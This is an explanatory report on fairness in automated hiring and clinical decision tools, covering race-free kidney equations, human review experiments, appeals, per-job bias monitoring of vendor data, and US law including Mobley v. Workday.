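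Some philosophers defend strict equality even when nobody gains directly, because they think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Mittelstadt and colleagues find two practical arguments more convincing. Levelling down can remove an unearned advantage, as when a college cuts funding for its men's teams because it can't afford to give women's teams as much. It can also create pressure for change, as when a county in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Similarly, a developer could make a system worse for its most profitable customers until the company fixed it for everyone.

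These arguments apply better to scarce goods and temporary protests than to diagnosis. Finding a White patient's cancer doesn't use up a Black patient's chance of a diagnosis, and a hospital can pressure a vendor by refusing to buy. Refusing also delays any benefit to patients, but it doesn't require knowingly giving anyone a wrong result. Tan and colleagues add that lowering accuracy for any group conflicts with a doctor's duties to do good and avoid harm.

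Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum for every group instead, such as finding at least 85% of cancers. A developer then can't get closer to the goal by making one group worse off. Groups may still differ above the minimum, and the hospital should report any gap because it could result from worse data or equipment for one group.

### Removing race from kidney formulas

Deciding whether to use a group trait in a prediction also means asking who gains and who loses. The best evidence comes from a simple medical formula rather than an AI system. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), researchers in 1999 relied on small studies and a false theory about creatinine levels when they added an adjustment that made Black patients' kidneys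 appear healthier.

Removing the race adjustment lowers a Black patient's estimated kidney function by about 14%, according to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*. American patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls below 20. A Black patient with an adjusted estimate of 22 would have had about 19 without the adjustment, and could already have been building up waiting time.

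In 2021, a task force recommended a new equation without race, and the US transplant network required it the following year. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* describes a further policy, effective January 2023, that gave Black candidates back the waiting time they had lost. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* covers a study of 181,314 candidates that compared transplant rates before and after this policy. By June 2025, 21,119 people had regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. Black candidates' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings and then levelled off.

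The rate for other patients did not change significantly, but some of them may still have waited longer, since two people can't receive the same kidney. If every extra kidney would otherwise have gone to these patients, who made up 69% of candidates, their rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000. The total number of transplants was also rising, which could hide such a loss.

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Some of the others may not have been diagnosed until their kidneys had failed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and some hospitals may have lacked the resources to search for laboratory tests done years earlier.

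The new equation also changed other patients' estimates, because its developers fitted one formula to everyone. *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* cites a projection that diagnoses of chronic kidney disease would rise by 11% among Black adults and fall by 20% among other adults. Losing a diagnosis helps people who don't have the disease, but those who do have it may miss early treatment. The same paper found the new equation more accurate than the old one for both Black and White patients.

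Removing the race term from the kidney function equation may also harm some Black patients. Doctors reduce the dose of certain cancer drugs when kidney function is low, and trials may exclude such patients. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black trial participants. When the race term was removed, the number who would be excluded or have their dose adjusted rose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. The effect today is probably smaller, because deleting the term from the old equation, as the simulation did, lowers estimates more than switching to the new equation does. A lower dose is also appropriate for patients whose kidneys really are weak.

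A better measurement can replace race as a proxy. Equations that estimate kidney function are more accurate when they add cystatin C, another substance in the blood, than when they use creatinine alone. Yet UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* reports that the race-free creatinine equation may do more to narrow the racial gap in waiting time. A hospital could reasonably use the more accurate equation to choose a drug dose, because too high or too low a dose is dangerous, even if the transplant network prefers the creatinine equation for its waiting list.

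### Privacy and the ability to test

To give back the waiting time that Black transplant candidates had lost, transplant programmes had to identify every Black candidate on their lists, according to CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado. A hospital that had stopped recording race to avoid discrimination could not have restored that time.

The privacy risk of collecting such data differs by trait. Colleagues can often guess a person's race, but a leaked disability record may expose a diagnosis that an employee has told nobody at work about. A record of someone's first language can be a clue to their immigration status, though a clinic may need it to book an interpreter.

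Without any group data, an employer that rejects disabled applicants twice as often as others can't discover that it does, and the applicants can't prove it. But testing for discrimination needs much less information than compensating the people a system has harmed, which requires knowing exactly who they are. A paired test uses invented people, and a check of selection rates needs only a sample of anonymous answers about group membership.

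Randomised response offers more protection when a question is sensitive. Each applicant privately flips a coin. If it lands heads, they say truthfully whether they are disabled. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A "yes" reveals little about any one person. If 30% of applicants answer "yes", about 25 percentage points come from the second flip. The other 5 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 10% of applicants are disabled. An employer can make this estimate separately for the applicants it selected and those it rejected, and compare the results.

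This method gives less precise estimates. To estimate a share of 10% with the same margin of error, the employer needs about nine times as many answers as it would with a direct question, so the method suits large employers. A small employer could pool its answers with those of other employers or rely on testers. Any organisation should decide what it would do about a gap before it asks people for the data, because it has no good reason to ask if it would do nothing.

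### Efficiency, representation and neutrality

According to an essay on the economics website Econlib, hiring software can't achieve three goals together when groups start from unequal positions: efficiency (picking the people most likely to perform well), representation (hiring from each group roughly in proportion to its share of applicants) and formal neutrality (applying the same rule to everyone). In the hiring example, a single cutoff is efficient and neutral but selects far more people from group A. Taking 350 people from each group requires a different cutoff for each. A lottery is neutral and representative but would select only about 245 qualified people.

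If the scores are right and the number of places is fixed, representation reduces efficiency even when the employer gives up neutrality. This conflicts with the essay's claim that an employer can have any two of these goals. As the essay describes it, combining efficiency with representation means accepting less accurate predictions, and in the example this option loses 75 qualified people. Two cutoffs only make the loss smaller than it would be with a lottery.

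The loss also grows gradually. With a single cutoff on calibrated scores, the last person selected from group A and the first person rejected from group B are about equally likely to be qualified, so swapping them barely changes the expected number of qualified hires. Swaps between people further from the cutoff reduce that number much more. The employer can therefore narrow the gap in selection rates with little loss if it doesn't try to close it completely.

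The argument also assumes that the scores measure ability well. The essay uses Amazon's résumé tool as an example of an efficient and neutral system, but people who knew the project told Reuters that the tool's results were close to random. Amazon could have improved both efficiency and representation with a better tool. Giving every applicant the same test isn't clearly neutral either, since a timed game can measure one applicant's thinking and another's hand tremor.

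Econlib's advice is sounder than its triangle: employers should say openly which goal they are relaxing, and leave discretion where others can monitor it.

### Record the trade-off so that others can dispute it

*Advancing health equity in proactive health management* recommends documenting trade-offs explicitly and justifying them clinically. A statement that a hospital or employer "balanced fairness and accuracy" gives nobody anything to check. A useful record compares the options in numbers of people, including the options the organisation rejected. For the hiring example, it could look like this:

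| Option | Interviews | Qualified people missed in A | Qualified people missed in B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 700 | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |
| 350 from each group | 700 | 200 | 15 | 1.0 |
| 500 from A and 350 from B | 850 | 100 | 15 | 0.7 |

The third option moves the cost to the employer, which pays for 150 more interviews. The table also shows that if the employer switches from the first option to the second, four qualified people in group A lose an interview for each qualified person in group B who gains one. Someone may still defend the second option because of past exclusion or because they distrust the records, but they have to state that reason.

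The rest of the record should cover the following:

1. The reason for the choice, the person responsible for it, and any objections from the people it affects.

2. The assumption that matters most, with the evidence that would overturn it. Here, it is that the records judge ability equally well in both groups. The employer could have experts reassess 100 rejected applicants from group B without seeing their scores, and promise to reopen the decision if many more turn out to be qualified than the records suggest.

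3. The results for each group at several other cutoffs, so that a critic who weighs the mistakes differently can work out which option they would have chosen.

4. A way to tell people how the choice affected them. The transplant network has proposed something similar in OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, under which hospitals would tell candidates whether they are eligible for extra waiting time and what happened to any application.

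5. A date for repeating the calculation with new applicants, and a deadline for answering objections.

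## Run the system with human review, appeals and monitoring

Many organisations rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said in one survey that they don't reject applicants without human review. Those reviews may be very brief, since a recruiter who spent one minute on each application would need 40 hours to read those for an average pymetrics position.

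The effect of human review also depends on which applications the reviewer reads. A recruiter who sees only the candidates the software recommends can turn down a weak one, but can't reconsider a capable applicant the software rejected. If "recommend" is the positive prediction, this review removes some false positives but no false negatives.

### Reviewers who follow biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) tested whether people correct a biased system. They recruited 528 people online, who made 1,526 usable decisions about 16 occupations. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. One candidate was unqualified, to disguise the purpose of the study. The other four were two White men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Earlier raters had judged these four about equally qualified, so choosing three qualified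 candidates meant favouring one racial group.

The researchers invented the AI recommendations so they could control the bias. The moderately biased recommendations matched the bias the researchers had measured in real embedding models, and the severely biased ones included every candidate from one group and none from the other.

| AI recommendation | Favoured White candidates, high-status jobs | Favoured White candidates, low-status jobs |
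|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25% | 23% |
| The other group only | 9% | 14% |

When the software was moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor followed them. When the software recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, they were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than without AI.

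Participants who called the recommendations unimportant did resist bias that matched a familiar stereotype, such as favoring White men for well-paid jobs. Severely biased recommendations of this kind moved their choices by only 4 points on average, compared with 49 points when the recommendations reversed the stereotype. Reviewers may therefore notice a bias they have heard about and miss a less familiar one, such as a language model's preference for women.

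The four main candidates in the experiment were equally good, so participants could follow the software's advice without choosing a worse candidate, and it was a convenient way to break a tie. The results show that biased advice can decide between close candidates, but not that people would follow it when it favors a clearly worse one. Another limit is that nobody's job depended on the choices, although participants with hiring experience did no better than the rest.

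Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link a racial group with high or low status. Taking the test shifted choices by about 13% towards candidates who didn't fit the stereotype. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and participants' scores didn't predict their decisions. An employer shouldn't treat such a test as protection against a biased system.

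### Reviewers who improve the result

Recruiters at Denmark's largest job portal, Jobindex, did better. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs that these recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, software suggested 100 people from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could check the list or skip it, then search the database themselves and contact anyone they chose. The table shows the ratio between the rates at which women and men in the database were chosen, so 1 means equal rates.

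| How candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI list, with no human | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters choosing from the list | 0.79 |
| The recruiters' own searches after checking the list | 0.88 |
| List and searches combined | 0.85 |

Recruiters decided when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. The ratios compare the people chosen with everyone in the database, so jobs in male-dominated trades would lower them even if recruiters treated the sexes alike. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may therefore come from differences between the jobs. A comparison within the same jobs is more reliable. For jobs where recruiters checked the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 and the people the recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.85.

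Recruiters probably weren't balancing men and women deliberately, because the search results hid names, photos and sex. Kaya and Bogers suggest closer reading as the explanation. In the jobs where recruiters checked the list, the ratio rose from 0.73 among the people whose summaries they saw to 0.78 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted. Men still had the advantage in 85% of job categories.

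Software can also push reviewers towards fairer decisions. *From bias to balance* (Recouvreur, 2026) describes research at Macquarie Business School on how HR professionals treat disabled candidates who are as qualified as other candidates. In one experiment, 238 HR professionals chose the disabled candidate in 34% of complex decisions, where a neutral result would be 50%. The gap was much smaller in simple decisions, perhaps because people fall back on stereotypes when a choice is hard.

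The researchers then compared ordinary AI assistance, which focused on efficiency or technical criteria, with a generative AI tool designed for inclusion, which prompted people to consider fairness and look at specific skills and evidence. The inclusion tool significantly increased the selection of disabled candidates in complex decisions, in some cases nearly doubling it. But in some scenarios people chose disabled candidates more than half the time. Nearly doubling a rate of 34% would take it well past 50%, so an employer could replace one bias with an opposite one of similar size. Before adopting such a tool, an employer should test it on pairs in which one candidate is clearly stronger and check that reviewers still choose that person.

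Bommasani and colleagues cite other studies with equally mixed results. In some, following an algorithm led employers to better or less conventional candidates. In another, people who used algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people who decided alone. Because the effect of human review depends on the algorithm's advice and the reviewers' working conditions, Wilson and colleagues argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that it isn't enough for rules to require a human in the loop.

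### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to reach an independent judgment. An organisation with too many cases should review fewer and give each one enough time. The cases it reviews should include a random sample of those the system rejected, which is one of the few ways an employer can learn about capable applicants the system wrongly rejected. An average pymetrics position would have about 1,000 rejected applications, and reviewing 100 of them for ten minutes each would take about 17 hours. If ten of those 100 applicants are capable, the system has probably rejected about 100 capable people in total, though the number could be anywhere from about 50 to 170.

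The reviewer also needs evidence that the system didn't have. Someone who sees only the same résumé and a low score has little basis for disagreeing. In hiring, a work sample or a short conversation can provide that evidence, and in a hospital, an examination can. Reviewers should write down their own judgment before they see the system's. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants chose evenly between the groups when they had no recommendation, which suggests this order could help, but the experiment didn't test it.

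Reviewers need the authority to disagree with the software. If they must write a justification only when they overrule it, agreeing takes less work. Managers should ask for a reason either way, and shouldn't judge reviewers by how often they agree or how fast they work.

If reviewers rarely disagree with the system, the system may be good or the reviewers may not be paying attention. To find out which, an organisation can tell reviewers that it will occasionally insert invented cases with plainly wrong recommendations, then count how many they catch. This check is still necessary with a better system. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters seemed to "fall asleep at the wheel", and experienced recruiters given high-quality AI did worse than inexperienced ones. The organisation should also compare impact ratios before and after human review, because reviewers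 may overturn rejections more readily for applicants from one group than from another.

### A usable appeal

People can appeal a decision only if they know that a system assessed them and what it measured. An email saying only that the employer chose other candidates gives an applicant nothing to dispute. If the email says that the applicant fell below the cutoff mainly because of a timed game measuring processing speed, someone with a hand tremor can explain that the tremor may have lowered their score.

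1. The person can appeal by phone, in writing or with someone's help. They need to give a reason to doubt the result, such as a wrong date or an inaccessible test, but don't have to prove that the software is faulty.

2. Someone who had no part in the first decision reassesses the case without seeing the score. If the test itself was the problem, the person gets an accommodation or a different assessment.

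3. The answer comes while it can still help. An employer can keep an interview slot open for a week, and a college should delay any penalty until it has heard the appeal.

4. A successful appeal restores the opportunity and corrects the record everywhere the organisation or vendor has sent it.

The last part matters most when employers share a vendor. Pymetrics reused game results for 330 days, so if one employer had overturned a decision based on a faulty result, that result would still have been in place for the next employer. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant whom employers repeatedly rejected. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to mark him down because of a mental health condition. An appeal to one employer would not have changed the others' decisions.

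Patients seldom know that a score affected their care, so doctors and nurses need a way to challenge the score on their behalf. People should also be able to appeal to a body outside the organisation. The student in England who had looked up synonyms got a partial remedy only by going to an ombudsman.

A system can make many mistakes and still receive few appeals. If 1,000 people are rejected, 20 appeal and 10 succeed, the other 980 rejections probably include more mistakes, though not necessarily half of them, because people with good grounds are more likely to appeal. People who are confident and have time to spare are also more likely to appeal. An organisation should use successful appeals to find faults, then look for everyone else affected by the same fault.

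### Check each job separately

Reviewers and people who appeal deal with one case at a time, so they can miss a disadvantage spread over thousands of decisions. Finding it requires monitoring, which means comparing groups' real results while the system runs. An average can hide the problem. In the pymetrics records, Black applicants' results pass the four-fifths rule across all positions combined, but 136 of the 772 positions (17.6%) that Bommasani and colleagues could test for Black applicants showed adverse impact.

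Invented figures for two jobs show how this can happen.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 120 of 200 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Warehouse worker | 80 of 100 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Both jobs together | 200 of 300 (67%) | 180 of 250 (72%) |

Black applicants for the analyst's job have an impact ratio of 0.67. But most Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, which has a high recommendation rate for everyone, so their rate across jobs is higher than White applicants'. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. For example, software that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could recommend men and women at equal rates overall. Even so, New York City's official example of a bias audit appears to merge data from different jobs and employers.

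Testing hundreds of positions will also produce some failures by luck. To limit these, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p-value in place k ≤ 0.05 × k/m

Every result up to that point counts as significant. With 772 tests, the limit is about 0.00006 for the smallest p-value and 0.006 for the hundredth smallest. The method aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the results it flags. After this correction, 82 positions (10.6%) still showed adverse impact against Black applicants. This lower figure is safer for describing the vendor as a whole, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much in enforcement, since an agency can choose to investigate a single employer.

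Grouping similar jobs can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematics, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81 overall, but eight of the 48 positions showed adverse impact after the correction. Across all the affected positions, recommending Black applicants as often as the most selected group would have advanced 11,513 more of their applications. Results were worse for overlapping groups. For example, positions with adverse impact against Black women received 44% of Black women's applications.

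For 974 of the 1,746 positions, too much data on race was missing to test Black applicants' results, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may collect demographic data. A position that just met the minimum of 30 applicants with a recorded race would typically include about three Black applicants, too few to detect anything but an extreme gap.

The study also couldn't determine whether the games predict good work, or whether a different model would have met the employers' needs with less disparity. The 82 positions therefore warrant investigation, but the figures alone don't show that any employer broke the law. The figures also come from one vendor's games, and résumé software may behave differently.

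### Rejection by the same vendor's models

An employer can't tell from its own records what happens to people who apply to several employers. About 35,700 people applied to four pymetrics positions, and 10% of them got no recommendation. If the four screens were unrelated and each rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average for pymetrics positions, only about 3% would fail all four. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, but this result is less certain because it represents only about 21 of 522 people.

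Part of the reason is that forty-two models served more than one employer, and the same model gives an applicant the same score each time. More often, different models gave similar weight to the same stored game results. Differences in applicants' ability could also contribute, because accurate screens would reject the same weak candidates even if the screens had nothing in common. The earlier experiment with invented applications, in which rejections looked independent, can't rule this out because its designers made the résumés about equally appealing. The excess is real, but it is uncertain how much of it comes from sharing a vendor.

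When pymetrics scored a sample of 939 applicants with 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. That doesn't much help someone who applies for four jobs and doesn't know which models would recommend them.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm doesn't necessarily leave more people without work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether employers share one ranking or each use their own. With a shared ranking, the first employer hires the top candidate and the second hires the next, so a candidate rejected by one employer can still be hired by another. If three candidates compete for two jobs and every ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out either way.

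The effect on a particular group depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm were extremely biased against some group, sharing one would shut that group out, while using several might give its members a chance. But Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when only one algorithm is responsible. The pymetrics study supports this, since no single employer could have found the pattern of repeated rejection.

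Their argument is based on how many people have jobs, so it is less reassuring for someone kept out by a shared mistake. They accept that forwarding scores from one employer to the next would stop applicants from improving their chances, but reply that a reasonable shared algorithm would respond to new qualifications. Pymetrics came close to the score forwarding they set aside when it reused old game results.

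Hedden and Raghavan are more convinced by a different objection to relying on one algorithm: several independent ones provide more information, so a good candidate who scores poorly on one may score well on another. Combining them into a single shared score could preserve this advantage, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical. In the meantime, vendors can let people retake a test after an appeal or a change in circumstances, and count the people whom every client has rejected.

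### What to log, when to check and when to stop

For every decision, an organisation should log the date, the job or service, the information the system used, the score it gave and the cutoff. It should also record the version of the model and its instructions, since a vendor may change either. As the case proceeds, it should add the reviewer's first judgment, the final decision, any accommodation or appeal, and what happened later. It should log unfinished assessments too, and store answers about race or disability separately.

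How often to compare groups depends on the number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%, an employer needs about 380 people in each group. For 10% and 8%, which give the same impact ratio, it needs about 3,200. The average pymetrics position had fewer than 90 applicants recorded as Black. An employer can combine small positions without hiding the differences between them by calculating, for each one,

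shortfall = group's applicants × overall selection rate for that position − group members selected

and adding up the results. In the two-job example, the shortfall for Black applicants is 50 × 56% − 20, or 8, for the analyst's job and zero for the warehouse job. The total is 8, even though their combined selection rate is higher. Opposite gaps can still cancel out in this total, so the employer should also look at each position's figure.

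Results can change even if the model stays the same. At Jobindex, the ratio for the top of the AI list rose slowly over 27 months without retraining, possibly because different people had put their CVs online. But frequent checks produce false alarms. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so staff should confirm a first warning with new cases unless waiting could cause serious harm.

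The limits below are starting points, and each organisation should set its own before launch.

| Check | When | Pause the system if |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates for each position | After each hiring round, once there are enough applicants | An impact ratio is significantly below 0.8, new data confirm it, and the employer can't show that the job requires what causes it |
| Unfinished assessments and access problems | Weekly at first, then monthly | Someone can't complete the assessment and has no equivalent route |
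| Missed diagnoses by patient group | As confirmed diagnoses arrive | One group's rate is clearly above the agreed limit |
| Planted mistakes and reviewers' decisions | Monthly | Reviewers miss most of the planted mistakes |
| Paired tests | Before any change to the model, instructions or cutoff | The gap exceeds the agreed limit |
| A random sample of logged decisions | Monthly | Staff can't reconstruct how the system reached them |

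A named person should have the power to pause the system without approval from the department that benefits from it. The pause can cover one job or one group of patients if the fault is limited to them. The organisation also needs a working alternative, such as trained interviewers or the procedure doctors used before the system was introduced. Without one, an employer will be reluctant to switch off a faulty system. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that an outage at a large vendor could delay hiring at thousands of employers.

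Before restarting the system, the organisation should test the repaired version on the cases that exposed the fault and on new ones. It should also use the log to find and reassess the people the faulty version rejected or overlooked, because the repair helps only people assessed later.

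## Meet the legal duties

Discrimination law generally applies to a decision whether a person or software made it, so an employer that buys a screening tool is still responsible for the tool's rejections, whatever the vendor promised. Newer laws add duties specific to software, such as telling applicants that it is being used or publishing test results. The duties depend on the country, the use and, in the United States, the state or city.

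### Adverse impact after the federal retreat

Title VII bans adverse impact in hiring, and only Congress can repeal that ban, but federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to deprioritise adverse impact cases. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on adverse impact.

The government still pursues what it regards as deliberate exclusion. In February 2026, Elegant Enterprise-Wide Solutions agreed to pay $9,460 over AI-written job advertisements that excluded US workers, according to Insurance Journal's *AI-Generated Job Ads Discriminated Against US Workers, Says Civil Rights Unit* (2026).

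Rejected applicants can still sue over adverse impact. They must first complain to the EEOC, within 180 or 300 days depending on the state, and get a notice allowing them to go to court. The EEOC issues these notices even when it doesn't investigate, but applicants then lose the investigation, in which the agency can demand an employer's records at no cost to the applicant. A private plaintiff usually sees those records only after persuading a judge to let the case continue.

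The possible reward is also small. A court can order the employer to stop the practice and pay lost wages, but Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. One person's claim will rarely cover the cost of statistical experts, so lawyers look for cases they can bring on behalf of thousands of people.

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, but two federal appeals courts have held that only existing employees, not applicants, can use it to challenge adverse impact.

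Students and patients have weaker legal protection than job applicants. Title VI, which bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes, covers most schools and hospitals. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination. That left federal agencies to enforce the rules against adverse impact, and the Education Department has now stopped doing so. If a dropout-risk score unintentionally disadvantages a Black student, the student would have to rely on another law, probably a state one.

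### Mobley v. Workday

The most important private lawsuit over AI hiring is against a vendor. In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software, and every one rejected him. According to HR Dive, he inferred that the rejections were automated because many came immediately or in the middle of the night.

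Workday was not the employer, so Mobley needed a legal basis for holding it liable. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated traditional hiring functions to it, such as rejecting candidates. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024). A vendor is not liable as an agent if the employer uses its software only to apply criteria the employer chose, just as the maker of a spreadsheet would not be.

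In May 2025 Lin let other applicants join the age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines the group as people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday from 24 September 2020 and were denied a recommendation. Applicants were denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and that result either reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

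Lin did not find that the software discriminates. At this stage Mobley only had to make substantial allegations that the applicants' situations were similar. Workday objected to the scale, saying that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

Under the order, the injury is also defined as having to compete on unequal terms, not the loss of a particular job. Applicants can therefore ask the court to stop the practice without proving that they were qualified, although they may need that proof to get damages.

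Lin also accepted that the software's effect may vary between employers, as long as statistics can show its net effect. This makes a joint lawsuit possible, but opposite effects at different employers could cancel out, as they could in a pooled audit.

In 2026 the court let most of the case continue but denied the plaintiffs one important source of evidence:

- In March, Lin let the adverse impact claims proceed, according to Mealey's' *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). Workday wanted to appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring such claims over age, but in July Lin refused, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records. The disagreement with the two appeals courts therefore remains.

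- In May, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated them and attorney-client privilege applied. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe the order.

- On 22 June, Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, even for applicants living elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that under this law a vendor answers for its own conduct, whether or not its customer is liable.

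The June ruling also let a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer argue that the software can infer illness from medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and struck the theory that Workday is liable for using the tools in its own hiring, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either.

On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer chooses whether to switch on the three disputed features and how to configure them, and that two companies built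 the features using different data. It also says that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

To win, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify a specific practice and show that the practice caused the disparity. Workday's strongest argument is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin had suggested using graduation years as a substitute for age, at least for finding people to notify.

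Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But people who joined a lawsuit over being rejected will report rejections from both groups. A useful comparison would include all applicants and check whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger ones is larger where the feature is on.

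Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Almost four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software disadvantages anyone. The case has shown that a vendor can face such a claim, but also that applicants can wait years for evidence an agency could have demanded at the start.

The privilege ruling also matters to buyers, because a vendor that tests through its lawyers can look for problems candidly but can also keep bad results from the people they concern. An employer's contract should require the vendor to run tests and disclose their results.

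### Disability and healthcare

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) is better suited to small and varied groups than Title VII, because a claim doesn't have to rest on group statistics. An employer may not use a test that screens out a disabled person because of the disability, unless the test is related to the job and the business needs it. The test must also measure the intended skill and not the impairment. An applicant whose hand tremor lowered her score in a timed game could therefore have a case, even if no other applicant had a tremor.

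Employers with at least 15 staff must also provide reasonable accommodation unless it would cause undue hardship. The duty usually begins when an applicant asks, but she may not realize she needs to ask if she doesn't know what the game measures. In 2022 the EEOC published guidance on applying these rules to AI tools. It took the guidance off its website in January 2025, but the duties come from the statute and have not changed.

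The ADA limits what employers can ask about disability before a job offer, which makes it harder to check a tool for disability bias. The EEOC has accepted voluntary disability questions that support affirmative action, so a US employer that wants to monitor its results should confirm that its form fits this exception.

In healthcare, the main federal law is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by providers that receive federal money. A 2024 health department rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", from simple formulas to AI. From May 2025, the rule required providers to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

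This duty applies clearly to the old kidney equation, which included race. It applies less clearly to the medical-cost software, which had no field for race but still underestimated Black patients' needs. The general ban would cover such a tool, but a hospital that checked only for suspicious inputs would miss it. Courts also disagree about whether patients can sue under Section 1557 over adverse impact.

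### When a correction is itself discrimination

Under US law, an employer can be liable for a disparity and also for the way it tries to remove one. Since 1991, Title VII has ruled out some of the most direct technical corrections by forbidding employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Employers have more legal freedom to correct a test before giving it than after seeing the results. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because few Black candidates had scored high enough. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city because an employer that discards results on the basis of race needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for adverse impact. The Court added that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that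 everyone has a fair opportunity.

| Correction for a racial or sex gap in hiring | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| Remove a feature that the job doesn't require | Lawful |
| Choose the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models before anyone applies | Probably lawful, though courts have not settled it |
| Reweight training records by group, then score everyone by one rule | Uncertain |
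| Discard results after seeing which group did badly | Unlawful without strong evidence of liability |
| Use separate cutoffs, or favour one group in borderline cases | Unlawful for employment tests |

The federal retreat makes the uncertain cases riskier. Federal agencies are now less likely to pursue an employer that ignores a disparity, and they may scrutinise one that corrects it. Private plaintiffs can still sue either employer. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that men, White people and other majority groups need no extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim. A language model that favours women or Black candidates is therefore no safer legally than one that favours men or White candidates.

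The rules for disability and age are different. The ADA gives non-disabled people no claim for being treated less favourably than disabled people, and the federal age law allows employers to favour older workers over younger ones. The law often requires extra time for a disabled applicant, even though this changes the test for one person because of a protected trait.

### City and state laws

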